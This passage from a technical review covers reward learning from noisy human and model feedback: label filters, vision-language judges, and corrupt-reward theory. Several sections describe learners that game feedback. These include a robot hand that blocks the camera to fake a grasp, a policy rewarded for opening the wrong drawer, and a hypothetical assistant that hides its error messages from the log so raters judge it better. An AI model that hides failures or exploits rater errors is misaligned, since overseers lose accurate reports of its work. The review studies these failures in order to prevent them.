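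The probability that the teacher prefers one clip to the other depends only on the difference between their returns. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. For a clip that leads by 1 point it is 73%, by 2 points 88%, and by 5 points 99.3%. Training adjusts the network to make the teacher's choices more probable. The loss for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the clip the teacher chose. If the model assigns 88% to a clip, the loss is 0.13 when the teacher chooses that clip and 2.13 when the teacher chooses the other. The agent then trains on the predicted reward instead of a true one, and the teacher compares clips of its new behaviour.

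The formula already allows for errors that depend on how close two clips are in quality. A teacher who follows it often picks the worse clip when the two are nearly equal, but rarely when one is much better. With enough labels, these errors do no lasting harm because the learner accounts for them, but errors that follow a different pattern can mislead it.

### The usual simulated mistake

Researchers mostly test these methods with simulated teachers, so that they know the correct answers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defined a standard set of these teachers. An "oracle" always picks the clip with the higher true return. The "mistake" teacher does the same, then flips its answer with a fixed probability of 10%. Of the others, one follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and one declares a tie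 when the returns are close. The two learning algorithms in the benchmark often performed badly with the mistake and Bradley-Terry teachers, which sometimes gave wrong labels.

Most of these teachers answer differently depending on the pair, but flipping labels with a fixed probability became the usual test of robustness to wrong labels and is still in use. The simulated users in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) have several of the other B-Pref weaknesses, and the experimenters then flip each definite label independently with the same probability.

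The same rate of wrong preference labels can harm learning more in some tasks than in others. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but considerably harmed learning in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Flip probabilities that depend on the pair

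Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed probability with a function N(τ₁,τ₂), the probability that the teacher gets this particular pair wrong. If T is the probability that a perfect teacher prefers τ₁, the imperfect teacher prefers it with probability

T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N.

A constant N gives the usual uniform error. The other kinds they tested concentrate the wrong labels on particular pairs:

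| Kind of error | Pairs that get wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips whose recorded states and actions are almost the same |
| Encoding | Clips that are close together after a neural network has compressed each into a shorter list of numbers |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ greatly in the torques applied to the joints |
| Margin | Clips to which the learner's reward model gives almost equal returns |
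| Hybrid | Clips that score highly on a weighted mix of margin and one of the other three |

Magnitude errors represent a teacher who cannot judge movement that looks unstable. The published formula for them seems incomplete. For a torque difference of 3, it gives a flip probability of 4/5 if the clip with the larger torques comes first and 1/5 if it comes second. This contradicts the general definition, which requires the flip probability to be the same in either order. The formula's probabilities also average one half across the two orders, so the formula alone could not produce the error rates in the experiments. Li and colleagues may have used the torque difference only to rank the pairs.

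Margin errors depend on the learner as well as the teacher. Before each round of labels, the simulation finds the pairs of clips whose scores under the current reward model are closest and flips all of their labels. No human teacher knows those scores. Early in training, when the reward model is poor, it may score a fall and a good stride equally, so the simulated teacher mislabels an obvious case.

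### How RIME filters labels, and what gets through

Li and colleagues tested these errors on *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method designed to resist wrong labels. Like REPaIR, RIME keeps, discards or reverses labels, but it has no true reward to check them against, so it compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. It measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the teacher has made a definite choice, this equals the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the chosen clip. RIME reverses a label if the divergence exceeds 6.9, which means that P is below about 1 in 1,000. It keeps the label if the divergence is below a second, lower threshold, and discards it if the divergence falls between the two.

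The method relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the wrong labels are the exceptions, they have large losses early in training. A short argument provides the lower threshold. Assume that the loss for the correct label is at most ρ on every pair. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and the wrong choice at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

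−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the trusted labels in the last update. Because the agent keeps producing clips unlike those the model has learned from, RIME also raises the threshold by an amount that shrinks during training.

The bound guarantees that wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69). But when ρ is that low, the model gives every correct choice a probability above 50%, so it already ranks every pair correctly. The model can get close to this when errors are uniform, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber wrong ones.

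Patterned errors can pass the filter in two ways. If the model gives the better clip a probability of only 55%, a wrong label has a loss of 0.80. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.94 even before the allowance, so RIME accepts the label. The model may also learn the pattern. If every label on a certain kind of pair is wrong, no correct label contradicts them, and the model comes to predict the wrong choice. A correct label on such a pair would then look like the mistake, and RIME could discard or even reverse it.

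RIME's filter works well against uniform errors. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME succeeded 80% of the time in a task where a robot arm presses a button, while PEBBLE, the unfiltered method it builds on, succeeded 22% of the time. In a simulated walking task, RIME's average return was 741 and PEBBLE's was 431.

### Results in three locomotion tasks

Li and colleagues trained RIME to control three simulated bodies, Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong. The learner received 1,000 labels in Walker, 1,000 in HalfCheetah and 4,000 in Quadruped, and each condition had five runs. The table gives the mean final returns with 30% of the labels wrong. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues reported returns of about 959 in Walker and 678 in Quadruped when RIME learned from correct labels.

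| Errors in 30% of labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Encoding | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Encoding hybrid | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Errors that followed a pattern were more harmful than uniform errors in HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but often less harmful in Walker. The largest difference was in HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate, where the mean return was 308.52 with uniform errors, 2.22 with margin errors alone, and 0.04 with the distance hybrid. In Walker at 30%, the return was 662.56 with encoding errors and 362.65 with uniform errors. At 40%, encoding errors no longer gave the higher return (94, against 120 with uniform errors).

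Li and colleagues compare eight patterned kinds of error, including a further one designed to defeat RIME, with uniform error at four rates in three tasks. By their count, the patterned errors left a lower mean return in 65 of the 96 comparisons: 30 of 32 in HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 in Quadruped and 11 of 32 in Walker. They emphasise the result at a 10% error rate, where patterned errors were worse in 83% of comparisons, but at 20% the share was only 46%.

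There is less evidence here than these counts suggest. All eight comparisons at a given rate in a given task use the same five uniform runs, so one unusually good baseline can decide all of them. In Quadruped at 10%, the uniform runs averaged 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and magnitude errors counted as worse with an average of 568. The experimenters also tried several weights for the magnitude hybrid in each condition and kept the "optimum", which presumably means the most harmful. They did not tune uniform error, so the comparison is biased towards making the hybrid look more harmful.

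Three robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, showed the clearest differences between kinds of error. Magnitude errors in these tasks depended on how far the arm's tip moved. With 40% of the labels wrong, returns in the three tasks were 1,792, 2,755 and 2,907 under magnitude errors; 220, 972 and 1,238 under uniform errors; and only 37, 451 and 68 under margin errors. Knowing the error rate alone would not have been enough to predict whether the robot would learn.

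### Whether the filter was to blame

Li and colleagues describe an error as harder to detect when RIME's return is lower with it. But a low return can also mean that RIME missed no more errors than usual and that each one did more damage. They separated the two explanations to some extent by constructing errors meant to pass RIME's filter, flipping the labels whose wrong version disagreed least with the reward model's prediction. This required knowing the right answers, so no ordinary teacher would produce such errors. At every error rate, the return with these errors was lower than with uniform ones in HalfCheetah but higher in Walker, so errors that pass the filter do not always do much damage.

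Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE; SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs; and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. If the best method is the one with the highest mean final return in their tables, the figures are 81%, 50% and 28%, so they may have used a different criterion.

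Defining failure as missing first place also makes it easy to fail. If four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. Judged by final returns, RIME came first in six of the 12 conditions with uniform errors (50%) and in 39 of the 84 with patterned errors (46%). How often it came first hardly depended on whether the errors had a pattern.

The case against the filter is stronger in HalfCheetah at 40%. With the distance hybrid, PEBBLE earned 280 and RUNE 240, while RIME earned almost nothing. With margin errors, the three methods without a filter earned between 171 and 211, and RIME earned 2. The methods received different wrong labels, because these errors depend on each learner's own reward model, but the gap is large, as one would expect if RIME had learned the wrong ranking and then discarded the labels that contradicted it.

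### How often, how wrong and at what cost

The share of wrong labels leaves out what each error does. A better measure adds up, over all kinds of pair,

how often the pair occurs × how often its label is wrong × what a wrong label costs.

Suppose two teachers each mislabel 10 pairs of clips out of 100. One confuses clips whose true returns differ by 0.1, and the other confuses a fall with a good stride, where the returns differ by 10. If we measure each error by the return lost by preferring the worse clip, the first teacher's errors total 1 point and the second's total 100.

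The actual cost also depends on how a label changes the reward model. This is easiest to see if the model is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and height. Training on one label then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − P) × (features of the chosen clip − features of the rejected clip),

where P is again the probability the model gave to the teacher's choice. If two clips are almost identical, the difference in features is close to zero, so even a wrong label barely changes the weights. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the mild effect of distance errors in Walker and HalfCheetah, pointing out that similar clips have similar rewards.

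Two clips with equal predicted returns may have very different features, such as a fast, unstable run and a slow, steady walk. P is then 0.5 and the difference in features is large, so a wrong label moves the weights far in the wrong direction. Correct labels are also most useful for training on these pairs. Consistent with this, margin errors were worse than distance errors at every rate in HalfCheetah, and the hybrid of the two fell between them at 10%, 20% and 30%. The Quadruped results fit this explanation less well, because the hybrid was worse than either kind alone at those three rates.

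The learner partly determines how often each kind of pair appears, because it chooses which clips to show. Lee and colleagues found that in Quadruped, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain gave higher returns than choosing pairs at random, even though a teacher who could declare ties did so more often on the uncertain pairs. If the teacher guessed instead of declaring ties, the same strategy would collect more wrong labels than random choice.

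### Vision-language models as teachers

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) used such models to compare images of a robot's progress, and expected them, like people, to have more difficulty when two images are similar. In its tests, the models gave more correct labels than incorrect ones in every task.

Li and colleagues used a similar set-up to find out where such a teacher makes errors. They tested three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 VL model, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model first described two images and how they differed in relation to the goal. It then chose the better one or answered that it was unsure, in which case the learner ignored the pair. In CartPole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright, and a return closer to zero is better. In the soccer task, a robot arm must push a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers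 trained agents on labels with uniform errors at the same rates.

| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

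The smallest model's CartPole labels were barely more accurate than chance overall, but the agent learned most of the task from them. Most of the mistakes were on pairs of near-identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left in one and slightly right in the other. A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose the model guesses at random on the 90% of pairs that are near-identical and is 92% correct on the rest. Its overall error rate is 45.8%, but only 8% of the labels the agent can learn from are wrong. If the same overall error rate applied evenly to all pairs, 45.8% of those labels would be wrong too.

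The soccer images were harder for the models to interpret. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, and in one example the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. Such an error can reverse a comparison between success and failure, so it does much more harm than confusing two similar pole angles. The agent failed to solve the task with labels from any of the models and also with uniform errors at the same rates, so the returns provide little evidence about which kind of error was worse on this task.

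Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so differences between their results could be due to chance. Agents trained with the vision-language teacher also did better in only some comparisons. In CartPole, agents trained on uniform errors did better when 7.0% and 0.8% of labels were wrong.

Vision-language models also make errors unrelated to similarity. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that small models preferred the second image in at least 80% of their labels in four Meta-World tasks. If the better image comes second half the time, a model with this bias can be right on at most 70% of pairs. Randomising the order of the two images prevents the bias from consistently favouring one kind of behaviour, and asking about each pair in both orders reveals which labels depend on position.

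Larger models still have difficulty judging progress. In tests for *PROGRESSLM* (2026), GPT-5 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated how far a task had advanced better than smaller models did, but their estimates still depended heavily on whether the example they compared against was in images or text. A model with only 3 billion parameters that was trained specifically to estimate progress had the best average scores.

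### Whether people make these errors

People have more trouble comparing similar clips. In a labelling test for *CLARIFY* (2025), participants struggled to tell clips apart when their returns were close. *DAPPER* (2025) used behaviours at known distances from a target and let participants say when they could not tell which was closer, which they did for around 60% of the most similar pairs. When they did express a preference, it was correct more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always correct once the difference passed a certain size.

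Participants judged only about 40 in 100 of the most similar pairs and got fewer than a fifth of those wrong, so there were fewer than 8 wrong labels per 100 pairs. Forcing them to guess on the other 60 would have added about 30 errors, but more than half of the labels would still have been correct.

Margin errors in Li and colleagues' experiments are harsher than this because the teacher is wrong on every selected pair. A confused person guesses, and repeated guesses on the same kind of pair largely cancel out. To be wrong every time, a person needs a misleading view or a false belief, such as when the camera's position makes a gripper appear to hold an object. Li and colleagues also left out ties, arguing that they add no information for training and that non-experts may not recognise them reliably, although the participants in *DAPPER* recognised many of them.

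*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates errors that are closer to confusion. Drawing on psychological research, it gives an annotator a probability of choosing correctly that has the same form as GLAD's, but uses the size of the difference in reward instead of how easy an image is to label. Its annotators are never worse than chance, and their accuracy rises smoothly as that difference grows.

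Other human data are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and performed significantly better than PEBBLE, possibly because many of the disagreements concerned clips of similar quality. Cheng and colleagues do not report which pairs the disagreements concerned. Some may not have been mistakes, since the students knew only the goal and might have valued something that the experts had left out of the function. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that more closely resemble human ones.

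The share of labels that contradict the true reward is even higher in two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand handling a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports 60% in one and 55% in the other. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the 60% figure suggests that people judged by something other than the reward, unless the set is small enough for chance to explain it.

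### Methods that treat pairs differently

If designers know which pairs cause errors, they can leave them out. Li and colleagues tried this in Walker with errors on similar clips. When they also knew the error rate, they dropped that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, and the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. When they did not know the rate, they kept only the least similar half of the pairs, which helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. They acknowledge that knowing the kind of error in advance is a strict assumption. For a teacher who misjudges fast movements, dropping pairs of similar clips would remove good labels and leave the errors in place.

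Another approach is to select pairs that people can tell apart more easily, as *CLARIFY* and *DAPPER* both do. People labelled *CLARIFY*'s pairs more accurately. This approach helps when similar clips confuse people, but not when a person holds a false belief, which can lead them to give a confident wrong answer about two very different clips.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the content of the two options and the relation between them. The method is for language model answers, not robot clips. It attributes flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering, and assumes that the underlying human judgement follows the Bradley-Terry model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) presents SymPO, whose theory assumes that the error rate does not depend on the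 pair. The paper lists this as a limitation, because real preference data often violate the assumption.

If the task also has a true reward, even a rare one, a designer can limit the harm from wrong labels without identifying which ones are wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the labels to learn a score for each state, Φ(s), and gives the agent an extra reward based on the change in that score. For a step from s to s′, the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole path the intermediate terms cancel, so a wrong Φ can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. When label accuracy was close to chance, the agent's returns were no lower than those of an agent that learned from the true reward alone, while the returns of *RL-VLM-F* were lower.

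## A robot that only appeared to grasp, and why learners exploit such errors

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human comparisons of short video clips. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters judged from the camera's picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

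In the cup task, the robot's arm also sometimes blocked the camera's view of the cup. The vision system gave negative labels when it lost the cup, so the robot had an incentive to avoid those positions. The raters of the simulated hand, by contrast, mistook a blocked view for a success, so training made the hand block the view more often.

More labels would probably have repeated the mistake, because the next rater would have seen the same misleading picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the training method, did allow for human error. Its reward model assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however different the two clips are. Assuming this constant error rate stops the model from relying too heavily on any single label, but it doesn't help against a mistake that raters make every time they see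 a certain picture.

Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting labels on the agent's latest behaviour. When they used only labels from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. New labels can correct this error because people see the odd behaviour and rate it lower, but new labels could not correct the false grasp because the people who saw it approved of it.

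### How training finds errors in its favour

The hand could learn this without any representation of the camera or the raters. Early in training, it moves almost at random and in a few attempts happens to stop in front of the object. Raters prefer these clips to ones in which the hand is nowhere near the object. The reward model learns to score such clips highly, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that led to high scores more probable, so the hand stops in front of the object more often. Real grasps also earn approval, but they are harder to find by chance because the fingers have to close at the right depth.

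The error rate ε(s,a) can stay the same throughout this process. What changes is how often the learner visits each state and takes each action there. If d(s,a) is the share of its steps on which the learner takes action a in state s, the overall error rate is

Σ d(s,a) ε(s,a).

A designer who measures the feedback's accuracy before training measures it on the states and actions that the untrained policy visits. Training then shifts the policy toward states and actions that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

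The size of the shift depends on how hard the learner optimises. Designers often limit training by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with weight β, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

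Suppose an untrained robot hand grasps the object in 5% of attempts, blocks the view and so only appears to grasp it in 1%, and visibly misses in 94%. Raters score real and apparent grasps as 1 and misses as 0, so they are right 99% of the time.

| Multiplier for attempts that score 1 | Real grasps | False grasps | Misses | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 5% | 1% | 94% | 99% |
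| 100 | 72% | 14% | 14% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% | 83% |

The raters judge any given picture the same way as before, but their accuracy has fallen by 16 percentage points. The success rate has risen from 5% to 83%, so a designer who watches only that number would be satisfied.

If false grasps score slightly higher than real ones, stronger optimisation eventually reduces success. When a false grasp scores 1.2, the share of real grasps peaks at about 60% and then falls. False grasps outnumber real ones once 1/β exceeds about 8.

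Errors in the other direction, where raters wrongly mark down a good movement, become rarer with training because the learner stops making that movement. A source that makes mostly these errors can therefore seem more accurate after training, even though the learner has lost a useful behaviour.

### A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this shift with recent reward models that score a robot from camera images. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer stood partly open. Pulling the upper drawer further out and failing to open the middle one counted as a wrong-object failure. The arm's policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. They then trained the policy further with different rewards, including one from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success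 from eight frames and the instruction. As a control, they used the simulator's own measure of task completion.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Neither the success rate, which rose under all three rewards, nor Robometer's overall accuracy would have revealed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-object failure. The overall accuracy was high because about five in six failures were of other kinds, usually attempts that had made little progress, and Robometer was right on those more than 90% of the time.

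Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average across all attempts was 0.32. Under weak optimisation, the formula with β implies that an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above 0.32, so both became more frequent, while attempts that achieved little became less frequent.

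When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It identified the task as opening a drawer but not which drawer the instruction meant. A blocked view did not cause this error.

A second task shows that the same flaw can be harmful in one arrangement of objects and harmless in another. The arm had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in the second position. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

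The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition, the policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a designer can run before training. A person or simulator labels the outcomes of the initial policy's attempts, the reward model scores them, and the designer compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. It predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. But it works only if the designer knows which failure to look for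 and the initial policy already produces it. If the simulated hand had never blocked the view before training, the check would have found nothing.

They also removed the cause by having the simulator put every object the instruction did not name back in its original place after each attempt and render the frames again. The upper drawer then appeared unmoved, so Robometer no longer rewarded the robot for opening it. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator during training, and it would not have exposed the false grasp, because the hand itself created that illusion. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved was simpler, but it failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

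### Other misjudgements of success

General-purpose vision-language models make more basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot had pulled a drawer open. Training on these scores would reinforce the unfinished placement and discourage the successful pull.

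In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using rewards from a vision-language model. The rewards rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) separates failures like this one, where the reward model detects success that hasn't occurred, from failures where the reward is too weak or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in the first way, while the paper's own model, which was trained to judge progress, more often failed in the second. All the models sometimes missed brief events, misread partly visible objects, or gave credit because an object was near or lined up with its target. The false grasp would have exploited two of these weaknesses, since the view was incomplete and the hand was in about the right place.

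Stricter thresholds can remove some false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model was too optimistic in its yes-or-no answers, and substantially reduced false positives by counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. But a stricter threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, so a higher threshold would probably have rejected many of both. A higher threshold may also miss more real successes, and the yes-or-no answers in *VLAW* had already missed 7 out of 22.

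### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide a theory of human raters who cannot see everything. Different sequences of events can produce the same observations, as when a hand in front of an object and a hand around it produce the same picture. The rater has a belief B(s⃗|o⃗), the probability of each sequence of states s⃗ given the observations o⃗. The rater then compares attempts by their believed return, which is the average of the true returns G(s⃗) weighted by these probabilities:

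G_obs = Σ B(s⃗|o⃗) G(s⃗).

If each state always produces the same observation, and the learner has unlimited comparisons but assumes the rater saw everything, standard training selects the policy with the highest average believed return.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. An attempt's overestimation error is how far its believed return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is how far its believed return falls short. Each error is zero if the difference goes the other way. Compared with the policy with the highest true return, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average believed return are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower, meaning it gives up true return to make a better impression. Both definitions concern results, so neither requires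 intent.

They prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy is not among those with the highest believed return. This is because believed return equals true return plus overestimation minus underestimation. The selected policy has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher believed return, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

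### An assistant that hides its error messages

In one example, a software assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that depends on them. The drivers are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that the log doesn't record them, but hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point.

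Suppose the assistant hides its errors and the installation fails. The log then shows only that the drivers are in place, as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them. If the rater thinks both explanations are equally likely, the believed return is the average of 1 (stopping) and −5 (a hidden failure), which is −2. An openly logged failure has a return of −4, so hiding a failure makes it look 2 points better while actually making it 1 point worse.

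The table shows the average returns in two cases. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure. In the other, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true / believed return | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true / believed return |
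|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |
| stops | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |

In the first case, training selects the assistant that hides its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Training would not select this assistant if the rater's suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. In the second case, the assistant should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But the suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects an assistant that tries anyway and openly records its errors. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers true return by 3.5 points. In a simulation with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues confirmed that a standard learner made the choice favored by training in both cases.

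### When the rater's beliefs reveal the true return

A learner that knows what the rater believes can do better by treating each comparison as evidence about believed returns and working backward to the true ones. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of how the rater chooses, it learns the believed return of every set of observations, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

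Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return, again up to a constant, if and only if no change to the rewards could alter the true returns while leaving every believed return the same. They call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*.

The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Success is really worth 11 points in total either way. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons would be the same as if success were worth 1 point when the assistant would have shown an error and 21 when it would have hidden one. A learner that inferred those values would hide errors even though it had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly. In the simulation, the learner that accounted for those beliefs still hid errors when the chances of success and suspicion were both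 50%. It chose correctly in the 10% case, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the theory had left an ambiguity there too.

In another example, an assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message, but the assistant can choose a longer log that the rater dislikes reading. In this example, knowing the rater's beliefs resolves the ambiguity in the feedback. The standard learner stopped before installing NumPy when the rater tended to take silence as success, and used the longer log when the rater doubted that silence meant success. The learner given the rater's beliefs correctly installed NumPy with the default log in both cases.

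Lang and colleagues also show that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred return. The learner still needs a good approximation of those beliefs, which can differ from person to person. In a complex environment, people don't form beliefs about every detail of the state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them. Lang and Forré developed this idea in their 2025 work on evaluators' beliefs, described earlier. A designer could also avoid modelling the rater's beliefs by combining many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on a full view.

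### When the reward is wrong in some states

This theory assumes that raters make errors because they cannot see everything, whereas Everitt and colleagues make no assumption about the reason. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision process in which a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, alters the reward before the learner sees it. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy while losing every race.

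They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than a policy that knows the true reward function from the start. The impossibility result described at the beginning is that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy can have. This holds if the set of possible worlds includes every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

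The proof pairs each world with its mirror image, in which the true rewards are reversed. Suppose that in either world the best policy earns 10 points over ten steps and the worst earns 0. A learner that earns 7 points in one world behaves identically in the other and earns 3 there. Its regret is 3 in the first world and 7 in the second. The two regrets always add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5.

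A learner can fail even when it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are common, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. A learner that maximises the observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state. A learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do the same, because nothing it observes shows which state is corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both learners can have an average regret of 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

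### Feedback about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward observed there is falsely high, the agent has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is really worthwhile.

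Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback the agent receives there. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. For example, if two states may be corrupt, five reports are enough. If every state meets at least one of these conditions, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and its average regret then approaches zero.

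This requires that the agent can reach every state, and that the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, not on which state the feedback is about. A faulty sensor in the shower meets the second condition because it doesn't affect the feedback the robot gets in the kitchen. A teacher who sorts by colour doesn't meet it, because they give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks. Robometer's preference for the wrong drawer probably doesn't either, because the error comes from the pictures it is judging. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational or mistaken people probably require different assumptions.

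They recommend stories, which can describe almost any situation from anywhere, and careful human evaluations given in a safe place, such as a laboratory. Watching a person act gives less protection, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states the agent could soon reach. They proved these results mathematically but did not test decoupled feedback in their experiment.

### Choosing at random among good-looking options

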